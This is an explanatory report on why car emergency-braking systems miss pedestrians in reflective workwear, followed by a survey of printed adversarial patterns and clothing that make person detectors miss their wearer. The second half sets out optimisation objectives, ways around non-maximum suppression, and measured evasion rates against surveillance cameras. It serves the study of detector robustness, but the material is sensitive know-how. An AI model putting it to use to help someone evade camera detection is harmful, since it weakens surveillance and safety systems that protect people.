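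The Forester, the best car in the test, hit the dummy once in 53 runs, when the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux. IIHS states that the car still slowed by more than 80% in that run, but this is probably a misreading of the 82% in the table, which is an average over several runs. The test had 26 conditions with at least two runs in each, so 53 runs leave room for only one extra, presumably in the condition where the car hit the dummy. That makes five runs in the 82% average. If the car stopped fully in four of them, it slowed by only about 10% in the fifth. This fits the overall average of 98% that Kidd and Spivey give for the Forester. If the car had slowed by 82% in that run, its overall average would have been above 99%. The Forester therefore seems to have hit the dummy at close to full speed.

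### Certified workwear on the same track

Road workers wear reflective strips on fluorescent yellow or orange fabric, not on black, and Kidd and Spivey thought that the bright fabric might keep the whole human shape visible to a camera. They left the question to later research. The American Automobile Association (AAA) took it up nine months later in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), using a fluorescent shirt and trousers that met the American standard for high-visibility workwear (ANSI Class 3).

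Four cars approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h, five times in each condition. At night they used low beams and there was no street lighting. The driver released the accelerator after a warning but never touched the brake.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, workwear | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 of 5 avoided | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
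| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Overall, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs with ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 with workwear, so the workwear did not worsen the combined result. The Accord, however, neither warned nor braked in any of its five runs with workwear.

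Each condition was tested only five times. At night, the Accord reacted in three of the five runs with ordinary clothing and none of the five with reflective clothing. In one of those three, it braked but still hit the dummy. If clothing had no effect, all three reactions would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. That is weak evidence on its own, but the CR-V, from the same manufacturer, had already failed to react to reflective clothing in the IIHS test. The Malibu's apparent gain could easily be luck.

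Some cars warn so late at night that they have little distance left to brake. The Accord warned 17 to 18 metres before the dummy by day, but only 7 to 11 metres before it at night with ordinary clothing, when it warned at all. A car braking as hard as dry asphalt allows needs a little over 6 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so even a short further delay means a collision. The Camry warned at roughly 20 to 24 metres in all four conditions.

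These cars still did much better than earlier versions of the same four models, which hit the dummy in all 16 night runs of AAA's 2019 test and never gave a warning.

### Six more cars, and a child with a school bag

In October 2026 the German motoring club ADAC published a night test of six current cars: the BYD Seal, Dacia Duster, Hyundai Tucson, Mercedes CLA, Opel Astra and Tesla Model Y. The testers first found the highest speed at which each car, in each scenario, could avoid hitting an adult or child dummy without reflective clothing. They then changed the clothing and repeated the run at that speed.

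All six cars stopped for an adult dummy in a shop-bought safety vest. When the dummy wore certified workwear of the kind builders, paramedics and police officers use, nearly all the cars failed to recognise it or reacted far too late. Every car braked for a child dummy in dark clothing, but almost none did when it wore reflective clothing and carried a school bag.

The Mercedes was the exception in the test with the child, which ran out from behind a parked car. It did less well with the adult in workwear. *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, a report on the test in the Austrian newspaper Heute, describes late warnings and partial braking that did not always prevent the collision.

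The results cannot be used to rank the cars because each was tested at its own speed. Suppose that car A can avoid the child in dark clothing at up to 60 km/h and car B only at up to 30 km/h. If reflective clothing delays braking by half a second in both, car A might fail at 60 km/h but still stop from 45 km/h, a speed at which car B would hit the child in any clothing. If car B happened to pass at 30 km/h, a table of passes and failures would rank it above car A, even though car A is better at avoiding the child.

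The test method also affects how bad the results look. ADAC tested each car at the limit of its ability, where any delay causes a collision. A car that failed did worse than it had with dark clothing, but it might still have stopped from a lower speed unless it had not recognised the dummy at all. This may partly explain why ADAC found trouble with workwear in nearly every car, while AAA found it in one of four. ADAC's press release gives neither the speeds nor the number of runs, so it is unclear how much worse each car performed.

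Another weakness of the child test is that the clothing and the school bag changed together, which did not happen in the adult tests. A bag considerably alters a child's outline. Because the child was never tested in dark clothing with the bag, the test cannot show how much of the failure the reflectors caused.

### Glare, broken outlines or confused software

The track tests measured braking, speed and distance. They show that clothing affects how a car responds, but all explanations of why are still conjecture. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, a Czech report on the ADAC test, notes that ADAC did not determine the cause in any individual car. The results make some explanations more likely than others.

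One possibility is glare. A strip that shines in the headlamps could saturate the pixels around it, or cause the camera to shorten its exposure, which would turn a dim body black. AAA's daytime runs fit this. In daylight the workwear did no harm, with 19 of 20 collisions avoided against 18 of 20 in ordinary clothing, so its cut and colour are unlikely to be the problem without headlamps shining on it. (A daylight image also gives the detector far more to work with, which could compensate for almost anything.)

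Glare alone cannot explain the Mazda CX-5's results. A retroreflective jacket returns much more light than a few narrow strips, yet the car slowed by 53% to 62% for the jacket and never slowed for the strips. All six cars in the ADAC test also stopped for the vest, which has reflective bands. The position or arrangement of the reflective material must matter for these cars. The Honda CR-V braked for neither the jacket nor the strips, so glare remains a plausible explanation for that car.

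Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips break up the human outline, so the software receives a set of bright segments instead of one body. This would agree with the finding that image networks rely on local shape. It would also explain why the jacket and the strips gave different results, since a jacket shows the torso as a single bright block. But the strips also differed from the jacket in position, since they were on the arms and legs as well as the torso.

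ADAC's experts suspect that the height of the reflectors causes the failures. In *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, a dpa-AFX news report, the club's spokesman says that strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers or the clothes of a child on a bicycle, seem to confuse the systems, though he calls this a supposition. This explanation would make sense if the software had learned to ignore low bright spots, because roads are full of reflectors on posts, barriers and parked bicycles that a car should not brake for. The vest result supports the idea, because the adult's vest leaves the legs dark. AAA's result counts against it as a general rule, because three of its four cars coped with reflective trousers.

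A fairly cheap track test could distinguish between these explanations. Testers could put the same amount of reflective tape on the chest in one run and on the shins in the next, then repeat both runs with white tape that does not reflect headlamp light back to the car. If white tape on the shins caused the same failures, that would rule out glare as the cause. No one has published such a test.

ADAC argues more broadly that the sensors are adequate and the fault lies in how the software classifies road users. The evidence is indirect but reasonable. Every car had braked for the same dummy in dark clothes at the same speed, so its sensors could register a person at that distance, and reflectors make the person brighter. The failures also occurred with different equipment. According to Auto.cz, some of the six cars had camera and radar and some had only cameras. Two of the three IIHS cars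 had radar, so at least one of the two that ignored the strips had it.

The Mercedes's success proves that recognition is possible, as ADAC says. It is weaker evidence that software causes the other cars' failures, because the Mercedes may have a better camera as well as better software. Kidd and Spivey write that either the hardware is insufficient or the algorithms are too brittle.

The answer matters to owners because a manufacturer could correct a classification fault with a software update, even in cars already on the road. Only the manufacturers can find out quickly, by checking their logs to see whether the detector produced no box, a box with a low score, or a box with the wrong label. Mazda said in PA Media's *Car safety tech has ‘blind spot’ for high-vis jackets, study suggests* that its engineers were already using the IIHS results in their work on night-time braking.

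### Rain and fog

Bad weather is a useful comparison because it can hide a person from the camera altogether. Earlier in 2026, ADAC tested driver assistance in heavy rain and dense fog, also with six cars. Auto.cz reports that fog caused the most trouble, with some systems failing to recognise an obstacle or brake in time.

Fog scatters the light travelling from a person to the camera and reflects some of the headlamps' light back into the lens. In thick fog, the image may contain no usable trace of the person, in which case retraining a camera-only system would not help. The manufacturer would have to add a sensor that works in fog, or the car would have to slow down. Drivers also struggle to see in fog, but they can tell that visibility is poor. Failures caused by reflective clothing are stranger because the driver can see the person clearly and has no reason to suspect that the car has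 not reacted.

### What the rules and ratings test

All new cars in the EU and Switzerland have been required to have AEB since 2024, and since the summer of 2026 the system has also had to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, according to Blick's *Notbremsassistenten versagen bei Warnkleidung*. The rules do not require it to recognise people in reflective clothing. ADAC acknowledges this and says that it deliberately went beyond the legal minimum. In the United States, the federal road-safety regulator adopted FMVSS 127 in 2024. This standard requires pedestrian braking in daylight and darkness, and most new light vehicles must comply by September 2029.

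Consumer ratings test more than the law demands, but they do not vary the clothing either. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, tests pedestrian braking at night and considerably widened its range of scenarios in 2026, but Auto.cz reports that these still do not include differences in clothing. In the standard IIHS test, both the adult and the child dummy wear a black shirt and blue trousers. The Forester earned the highest night-time rating in that test, "superior", and the CR-V earned "advanced". The ratings ranked the two cars correctly but did not show how the CR-V would behave towards pedestrians in reflective clothing.

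Kidd and Spivey think the standard dummy may be part of the cause. Its specification ensures that it looks like a person to every type of sensor, which makes results comparable between laboratories. But it also gives manufacturers who want a good rating an incentive to tune their systems to recognise that particular figure in those particular clothes. If testers added a few outfits without announcing in advance which ones, tuning for one outfit would no longer be enough to earn a good rating. AAA also asks regulators and standards bodies to include high-visibility clothing in their tests.

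### Why to keep wearing it

ADAC, AAA and IIHS all hold carmakers responsible for fixing these failures. ADAC advises pedestrians, especially children, to keep wearing reflective clothing. It reasons that being visible to drivers protects them far more than braking system errors endanger them.

The Swedish insurer Folksam, whose figures appear in Dagens PS's *Livsfara*, estimates that a driver on low beams can see a pedestrian with a good reflector from up to 125 metres away, but one in dark clothes without a reflector from only 20 to 30 metres. At 80 km/h a car needs around 55 metres to stop on a dry road, including one second for the driver to react, so the driver can stop in time only for the pedestrian with the reflector. Dagens PS also cites a Finnish review of 23 pedestrians who died in darkness or at dusk without reflectors, in which crash investigators judged that a reflector would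 probably have prevented nine of the deaths.

ADAC does not quantify the trade-off. AEB matters only when the driver has failed to brake. Suppose that a car's system would prevent 60% of those collisions if the pedestrian wore dark clothes and none if the pedestrian wore reflective ones. Reflective clothing would then have to reduce the number of drivers who fail to brake by more than 60% to make pedestrians safer overall, which would be difficult. Few cars on the road today come near 60%, given that IIHS found a negligible effect of pedestrian AEB on dark roads, so pedestrians have little automatic protection to lose. The trade-off will become less favourable to reflective clothing as night-time braking improves, unless carmakers correct the fault.

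An adult choosing what to wear on an evening walk may face no trade-off, since the plain vest did not impair automatic braking in any of ADAC's six cars. People who have to wear full workwear on the road at night cannot choose and have the most reason to assume that an approaching car will not brake by itself. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) advises all pedestrians to be extra careful at night, even in high-visibility clothing.

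## How does a printed pattern make a detector miss its wearer?

The murals and reflective workwear hid people by accident, but in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) printed a pattern on a small cardboard square to hide someone deliberately. When a person held the square in front of their body, a YOLOv2 detector often missed them, even though their head and legs were still visible.

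The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes the attack by Thys and colleagues as the first physical attack on a person detector. Earlier researchers had fooled detectors with altered stop signs, which all have the same shape and usually the same colour. People differ in build, clothes and posture, so Thys and colleagues needed one pattern that would work on many different people.

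### What the search minimises

A computer finds the pattern through many small improvements. In general form, Thys and colleagues looked for the pattern P that minimises

E[ max s(x, t, P) ] + a · roughness(P) + b · colour error(P)

Here x is a photograph of people and t is a set of viewing conditions. The score the detector gives each candidate box in the altered photograph is s, and "max" takes the highest of these scores. E is the average over many photographs and conditions, and a and b weight the two penalties.

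An attacker improves the pattern using gradients. A gradient measures how much the detector's score would change if a pixel became slightly lighter, darker or redder, and software can compute it for every pixel at once. Engineers use the same calculation to adjust a detector's weights during training, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pattern until the detector's boxes are wrong.

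A pattern tuned to one photograph would probably fail when the light changed or the holder tilted the board. The program therefore varies the pattern at random during the search, for example by rotating it, resizing it or changing its brightness, so that it has to work on average across these conditions. This prepares the pattern only for the kinds of change the program includes, and later researchers kept adding new ones.

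The roughness penalty grows with the difference between neighbouring pixels, so it favours broad areas of colour over fine speckle, which a camera would blur at a distance. The colour penalty grows as the pattern's colours move away from those a printer can produce. Both penalties restrict the search for a pattern, so they can make it less effective in digital tests, but more of its effect should remain after printing.

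YOLOv2 gives each box an object score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and a class score for each kind of object. Thys and colleagues made patterns to lower the object score, the person score or the product of the two, and pasted them onto test photographs. At a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 still found 87% of the people it had originally detected when the patch was random noise. It found 78% with the pattern made to lower only the person score, 39% with the one for the product and 26% with the one for the object score alone.

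Lowering the person score tended to make the detector report a different object instead of no object. One pattern, produced by a search that used the product of the scores, came to look like a teddy bear, one of the objects YOLOv2 was trained to recognise.

### Why every box has to fall

Suppose that three candidate boxes overlap a person, and one another, closely. The threshold is 0.5.

| Case | Box A | Box B | Box C | Highest | Average | Result |
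|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Found by A |
| Pattern lowers A only | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Found by B |
| Pattern lowers B and C most | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.27 | Found by A |
| Pattern lowers all three | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Missed |

Without a pattern, non-maximum suppression keeps box A and deletes boxes B and C as duplicates. If the pattern pushes only A below the threshold, B becomes the best remaining box and the detector still reports the person in almost the same place. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason detectors are harder to fool than classifiers. Hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes may overlap one person, and the pattern has to suppress all of them.

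Minimising the highest score deals with this automatically. Once A falls below B, the search starts lowering B, and when the highest score is under the threshold, so are all the others. The average is less reliable, because it is lower in the third row of the table than in the fourth, yet the detector misses the person only in the fourth.

Using the highest score limits each photograph to providing information about one box at a time. Wu and colleagues therefore added up a penalty for every box. They squared the amount by which each score exceeded a low cut-off, so a high-scoring box counted for much more than several middling ones, and boxes below the cut-off counted for nothing.

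### Attacking positions and overlaps as well

In April 2026, Yan and colleagues published TriPatch, a method that also targets the position of the detector's boxes and how non-maximum suppression removes overlapping ones. Its objective mainly combines the average confidence of the person boxes, their overlap with the person's true box, and the overlap among the highest-scoring boxes.

A pattern can cause a miss by moving the predicted box, even if the box's score stays high. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a pattern has shifted the highest-scoring box 15 pixels to the left. Its IoU with the true box is 0.45, too low to count as a detection. Another box, only 5 pixels too far left, has an IoU of 0.78 and would count. But non-maximum suppression deletes it as a duplicate because it scores lower than the misplaced box and has an IoU of 0.60 with it.

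Suppose a pattern shifts the detector's box 15 pixels from the pedestrian's true position, far enough that the test records a miss and a false positive. A real camera system would still detect a pedestrian close to the right place, which might be enough for a warning. A drop in mAP caused by such shifts therefore exaggerates how well the pattern hides people.

The overlap term is harder to understand. Yan and colleagues write that it spreads the high-scoring boxes out or makes them delete one another. But as they define it, the term is smallest when the boxes do not overlap, so minimising it should spread them out, and non-maximum suppression would then delete fewer of them. Non-maximum suppression also keeps the best box in each cluster, so it can't remove a person's last box by itself.

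Removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5. However, the formulas for the position and overlap-removal terms also include the boxes' confidence, so minimising them lowers the confidence scores too. A comparison of mAP cannot separate these effects, so the result does not prove that the pattern disrupts positions or overlap removal.

TriPatch lowered mAP further than the 2019 method on all eight detectors. The comparison treated each detector's output on unaltered pedestrian photographs as 100%. TriPatch reduced mAP to 0.89% on YOLOv2 and 28.40% on Faster R-CNN, while the older method reduced it to 5.66% and 39.41%. On YOLOv4, the two methods were less than one point apart.

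### What "black-box" means for TriPatch

Yan and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who knows nothing about the target detector's architecture, weights or training data and sees only its final detections. But their search needs gradients, which the attacker can compute only on a model whose weights are available.

The two statements are compatible if the attacker runs the search on a substitute model. This is a transfer attack, which doesn't require seeing the target's detections, and it is what Wu and colleagues mean by "black-box". But the figures in the comparison with the 2019 method are white-box results, because Yan and colleagues designed and tested the patterns on the same detector.

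Yan and colleagues tested their patterns on detectors they weren't designed on, but the paper's text and the labels in its results table conflict about which model was the target. According to the text, patterns designed on seven YOLO models left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 32% to 44%. According to the labels, those figures are for patterns designed on Faster R-CNN and tested on the YOLO models. The text is probably right, because that would make Faster R-CNN the hardest detector to fool, as it was in the white-box tests.

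An attack can also be strictly black-box. Hu and Shi (2023) used only the target's detections and confidence scores in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*. Their program tries a group of candidate patterns, compares the scores, moves the candidates towards the best ones found so far, and repeats. This requires many queries to the target and suits coarse patterns with few adjustable parts. Someone trying to evade an unfamiliar camera can rarely see its scores, so a transfer attack is the more realistic threat.

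### From a board to a whole outfit

Unlike a stiff board, a printed shirt doesn't have to be held in place, but its cloth creases and stretches as the wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found that patterns made with the board method rarely worked on a moving wearer. They measured how a shirt deforms on a walking person and added these distortions to the random changes in the search.

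In digital tests on YOLOv2 at a threshold of 0.7, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with the cloth distortions and 48% without them. The board method reached 24%. Xu and colleagues counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found a second person in ordinary clothes, which excluded frames where the detector was failing anyway.

A pattern might also fail on a detector it wasn't designed for. When Xu and colleagues tested their patterns on such a detector, the success rate dropped to between 10% and 13%. They then designed one pattern for both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. It hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 53% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns designed for each detector alone.

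Wu and colleagues found that patterns transferred better from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN than from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv3. A pattern trained against YOLOv2 lowered a Faster R-CNN detector's average precision (AP) for people to 21.5%, slightly below the 23.5% achieved by the pattern trained against that detector. Patterns trained against Faster R-CNN models lowered YOLOv3's AP only to between 38% and 58%, while the pattern trained against YOLOv3 lowered it to 18%.

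A print on the chest also works only from the front. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes an attempt to solve this with separate patches for the face, arms and legs. Hu, Huang and colleagues instead covered the whole garment with a pattern in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022).

Repeating a finished patch across the fabric works poorly because the camera usually sees pieces of several copies and no complete one. In digital tests that counted YOLOv2's output on unaltered images as an AP of 1, the complete 2019 board pattern lowered AP to 0.352, but random cuttings from a fabric tiled with it lowered AP only to 0.827. Hu and colleagues changed the objective so that every part of the fabric had to work by itself, and random cuttings from their fabric lowered AP to 0.362. In physical tests, the clothes still worked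 less well from the side, where the camera sees less fabric.

Repeated patterns also leave visible seams, which can weaken the effect. Huang and colleagues place the seams in areas where the detector responds weakly. Because they target roadside cameras, they also design the pattern to work at steep viewing angles and to cause long runs of consecutive missed detections, which were rare with earlier patterns.

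Most of these patterns look strange to people. To make them less conspicuous, other researchers search among pictures from an image generator trained on real photographs, so that the result looks like an ordinary print. The resulting patterns are somewhat less effective. In the comparison by Yan and colleagues, all eight detectors had a higher mAP against a natural-looking pattern from 2021 than against the 2019 board pattern. On YOLOv3, mAP was 34.93% with the 2021 pattern and 13.89% with the 2019 one. Later researchers used 3D models of clothed bodies to spread natural-looking textures over whole garments.

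### Why the patterns work

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) describes patterned clothes that hid people from YOLOv2, but it leaves the reasons for the vulnerability to future work. Those reasons are still in dispute.

Part of the effect is simply covering. Wu and colleagues placed different rectangles over the people in their test images and measured AP.

| Rectangle on each person | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
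|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 82.2% |
| Random noise | 52.0% | 59.8% |
| Plain grey | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Part of a painting by Georges Seurat | 43.4% | 51.6% |
| Pattern designed on that detector | 10.7% | 23.5% |

Plain grey lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 32 points, more than half of the 59-point drop caused by the designed pattern. YOLOv2's score fell 16 points with grey and 53 with the designed pattern. The painting looks much like the YOLOv2 pattern to people, but it lowered scores little more than grey did, so a busy appearance does not explain the designed patterns' additional effect.

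Some of the remaining effect seems to have little to do with people in particular. On everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, patterns that Wu and colleagues designed to hide horses or buses lowered AP for people from 83.3% to 16.0%, whereas a grey rectangle lowered it to 35.8%. (The horse pattern hid horses less well than the grey rectangle did.) This agrees with the board experiment, in which lowering the general object score worked better than lowering the person score. The patterns may suppress the features that a detector uses to detect objects of any kind.

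Another explanation is that detectors may rely on texture more than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and neural networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time. If detectors weigh texture this heavily, a shirt with the texture of something else could override the human outline around it. The pattern that turned into a teddy bear fits this explanation.

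Burgert and colleagues think the hybrid pictures were unfair because the added texture filled the background as well as the object and contained colours and pieces of contour. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. The two research groups also measured different things, since a network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without needing that cue in an ordinary picture. But the shuffled-tile test, on which Burgert and colleagues base their case for local shape, also has a weakness, because the cuts create artificial edges that could themselves confuse a network.

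According to the local-shape account, a pattern interrupts the edges the detector uses to recognise a body and adds false ones. The false edges would have to cause much of the failure, since a board in front of the chest leaves the head, the legs and most of the outline visible. Huang and colleagues adopt this explanation for their own pattern, though it is extrapolated from classifiers to detectors.

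In the detector tests on tiled fabric, pieces cut from the tiled board pattern had much the same colours and fine texture as the complete pattern but lost most of its effect, so texture alone cannot explain how that pattern worked. But the fabric that Hu and colleagues designed worked wherever they cut it, as one would expect of a texture.

Part of the disagreement is over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, though each bottle has a shape. By that definition, a fabric covered with small false contours is a texture, but it could still fool a detector by disrupting local shape.

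With TriPatch patterns designed for each detector, mAP fell to 7.42% on YOLOv8 and 6.95% on YOLOv9, lower than on the older YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. These results show no sign that modern training protects detectors, as it might if local shape is the weak point. Such training made ResNet50 much less dependent on local shape, but nobody measured how much these detectors rely on it, and their training differs from that of the classifiers.

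A better experiment would optimise one pattern using only fine texture without contours and another using only outlines filled with flat colour, then test both on the same person detector with a grey rectangle as the control. If detectors rely mainly on texture, the pattern without contours should hide people almost as well as an unrestricted one. If they rely on local shape, the outlines should hide people better than the texture does. Shuffling or blurring a finished pattern would be easier but less informative, because almost any change to an optimised pattern is likely to weaken it.

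## How well do printed patterns work outside the laboratory?

Printed patterns can hide people from real cameras, though less often than digital tests suggest. Xu and colleagues designed a T-shirt that evaded YOLOv2 74% of the time in digital images and 57% of the time in physical trials. Clothing designs from 2025 and 2026 do better in both settings but still lose part of their effect when printed and worn.

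*REAP* (2022), a benchmark of patch attacks, notes that researchers run few physical trials because such trials are expensive. Most published success rates therefore come from images into which software pasted or rendered the pattern. It is unclear how well these rates predict results for printed patterns recorded by a real camera.

### What a camera changes

Some of the loss comes from fine detail. A rougher version of the T-shirt pattern reached 82% in digital tests but only 51% in print.

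Lighting is also hard to imitate in software. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) placed a printed patch among household objects and a picture of a person, changed one condition at a time, and then imitated each change digitally. When bright light overexposed the image, YOLOv3 did as well as it had without the patch, but brightening the digital version did not weaken the patch. Under coloured light, the detector's mAP was 0.40 with the real patch and 0.14 with the closest digital imitation. The researchers report this relative difference as a discrepancy of up to 64%, which is not a typical loss. The patch still worked when rotated up to 40° about two axes but lost its effect beyond 20° about the third, and a print on a bending, turning body rotates about all three.

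Printed patterns work less well at a distance, where they cover fewer pixels in the image. In the real-world trials in *DePatch* (2024), every pattern became much less effective at 4.5 metres, and two older designs almost stopped working. In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) filmed a patterned shirt from 2 metres, then shrank the video to a quarter of its width and height. The wearer then covered about as many pixels as they would at 8 metres, and the pattern's success rate against YOLOv2 fell from 89% to 7%.

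Cloth also folds and swings. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) designed one outfit with simulated cloth movement and another without it. In physical trials, the outfit designed with simulated movement hid its wearer in 86.2% of frames on average, compared with 56.6% for the other.

### A test with a roadside camera

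The most detailed recent trial is by Huang and colleagues, who published AdvSerial in July 2026. They printed their pattern on real garments and filmed the wearer with a surveillance camera mounted 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors. Outdoors, the wearer was 5 to 30 metres away, so the camera's downward angle ranged from 45° to about 10°.

This was a white-box test on YOLO-v5n, a small model from 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, an attack success rate of 74.8%. In simulation, the method reached 89.85% against the same detector.

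Mean confidence fell from 0.8430 in ordinary clothes to 0.3938 with the pattern. This average helps to estimate how much the result depends on the detection threshold, although it does not show how many people the camera misses. Scores with the pattern ranged from 0 to about 0.6, so the 133 images in which the detector found the wearer at a threshold of 0.5 must have scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and the 392 misses must have averaged about 0.34. At the threshold of 0.3 that Ma and colleagues used for their crosswalk camera, the detector would have found some of the missed wearers.

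The paper does not clearly state how many people wore the clothes. The 525 images, like the crosswalk frames, are not independent. If they came from ten videos, the number in the researchers' test of different movements, and had a correlation of 0.5 within each video, they would be equivalent to about 20 independent images. The 95% interval would then run from roughly 56% to 94%.

In the movement test, the detector found the wearer this often:

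| Movement | Ordinary clothes | AdvSerial pattern | Hu and colleagues' fabric (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 8.73% | 8.42% |
| Turning round | 100% | 17.58% | 21.67% |
| Swinging the arms | 100% | 29.27% | 61.34% |
| Walking | 100% | 35.63% | 53.28% |
| Running | 100% | 15.82% | 48.93% |
| Sneaking | 100% | 7.54% | 16.75% |

The new pattern worked least well when the wearer was walking, as people crossing a road usually are, with a success rate of 64%. Huang and colleagues suggest that moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and expose recognisable parts of the body. Running should do this even more, yet the detector missed the running wearer 84% of the time. Motion blur might explain the difference, or it might be chance, since there were only ten videos.

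The simulation also overestimated how well the pattern works from behind. It predicted a success rate of at least 95% from every direction behind the wearer, but with real garments, the rate against YOLO-v2 and YOLO-v3 dropped almost to zero from a few of those directions.

The researchers also tested four trackers. With DeepSORT, which depends on a detector, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74, or about three seconds at 25 frames a second. With SiamRPN++, which needs something else to find the person first but then follows them by appearance without new detections, the longest gap grew only from 6 frames to 8.

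### Three other trials with real garments

*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes camouflage designed to hide people from drones. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a pattern assembled from small tiles and designed to look like ordinary camouflage. The outfit by Zhou and colleagues is a shirt, trousers and a hat in an everyday style.

| | VFACamou | AdvTiles | Sequence-level clothing |
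|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2025 |
| Target model | Faster R-CNN and four others | Not stated | YOLOv3 and four others |
| People | One | Not stated | Not stated |
| Distance | Varied, no figures | Varied, no figures | 3 m at the start |
| Angles | Varied, from a drone | Full circle | Full circle, from about 65° above |
| Threshold | Several | Not stated | 0.3, with an IoU of 0.1 |
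| Success rate | Shown only in a chart | Above 90% at most angles | 86.2% on YOLOv3 |
| Missed in ordinary clothes | Not given | Almost none, in ordinary camouflage | Not given |

Of the three trials, only AdvTiles included an ordinary garment as a control, but its success rate cannot be compared with those of other trials without its threshold and target model.

The sequence-level trial is the best documented. Its threshold of 0.3 makes the attack harder than the usual 0.5 would, and so does its IoU of 0.1, because even a badly misplaced box counts as a detection. The average success rate fell only from 94.7% in digital tests to 86.2% in physical ones. The share of clips in which the detector never found the wearer fell much further, from 73.6% to 39.6% (19 of 48 physical clips). Each physical clip lasted just three seconds.

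The camera in that trial was 2.5 to 3 metres up and looked down at about 65°, so the wearer was one or two metres from the point directly beneath it. From that angle, a hat covers a good part of the visible person. Without the patterned hat, the attack's success rate fell from 86.2% to 61.7%. This view is realistic for a camera at a doorway, but we can infer little from it about how well the patterns would work on someone 20 metres down the street.

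### The same pattern on another detector

Yan, Liu and colleagues measured transfer by comparing patterns on eight detectors, using rendered figures, a threshold of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.1. They designed each pattern once on Faster R-CNN and once on YOLOv8. The table gives success rates for their own pattern and for the 2019 board method of Thys and colleagues.

| Tested on | 2019 method, designed on Faster R-CNN | 2019 method, designed on YOLOv8 | VFACamou, designed on Faster R-CNN | VFACamou, designed on YOLOv8 |
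|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2.70% | 2.40% | 93.02% | 53.74% |
| Mask R-CNN | 1.28% | 1.54% | 95.60% | 78.72% |
| RetinaNet | 6.14% | 6.66% | 89.72% | 57.96% |
| FCOS | 5.94% | 5.26% | 95.60% | 68.46% |
| SSD | 36.56% | 32.38% | 78.40% | 57.14% |
| YOLOv3 | 3.82% | 15.52% | 40.32% | 24.56% |
| YOLOv8 | 47.78% | 28.38% | 66.10% | 66.86% |
| YOLOv9 | 0.12% | 0.14% | 56.34% | 13.64% |

Both versions of the 2019 method almost always failed on five of the eight detectors. Poor transfer between detectors cannot fully explain this, because the pattern succeeded only 2.70% of the time on Faster R-CNN even when the researchers had designed it on that detector. Tiling the pattern over the clothing is a more likely cause, since this also weakened it in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

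Tiling can also make the pattern more effective. In digital tests on YOLOv5, Wang, Long and colleagues measured a success rate of 12.6% for the 2019 pattern as a single patch and 62.1% when they repeated it over the whole garment. The single patch did no better than random camouflage, which scored 12.8%. Huang and colleagues, however, measured 52.57% for the 2019 pattern on YOLO-v2. A published pattern's success rate evidently depends a great deal on who applies it, how, and to which detector.

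VFACamou transferred well to some detectors and badly to others, and the models' names did not predict which. The version designed on YOLOv8 worked far better on Mask R-CNN (78.72%) than on YOLOv9 (13.64%). The version designed on Faster R-CNN worked about as well on YOLOv8 as the version designed for YOLOv8.

AdvSerial's results conflict on how well patterns transfer between detectors. In one table, AdvSerial reports a success rate of 79.24% on Faster R-CNN and states that every pattern came from YOLO-v2. In its transfer experiment, however, patterns designed on YOLO models succeeded on Faster R-CNN at most 29.90% of the time. The first figure may belong to a pattern designed on Faster R-CNN itself. Until Huang and colleagues clear this up, the lower figure is safer to use for an attacker who does not know the detector.

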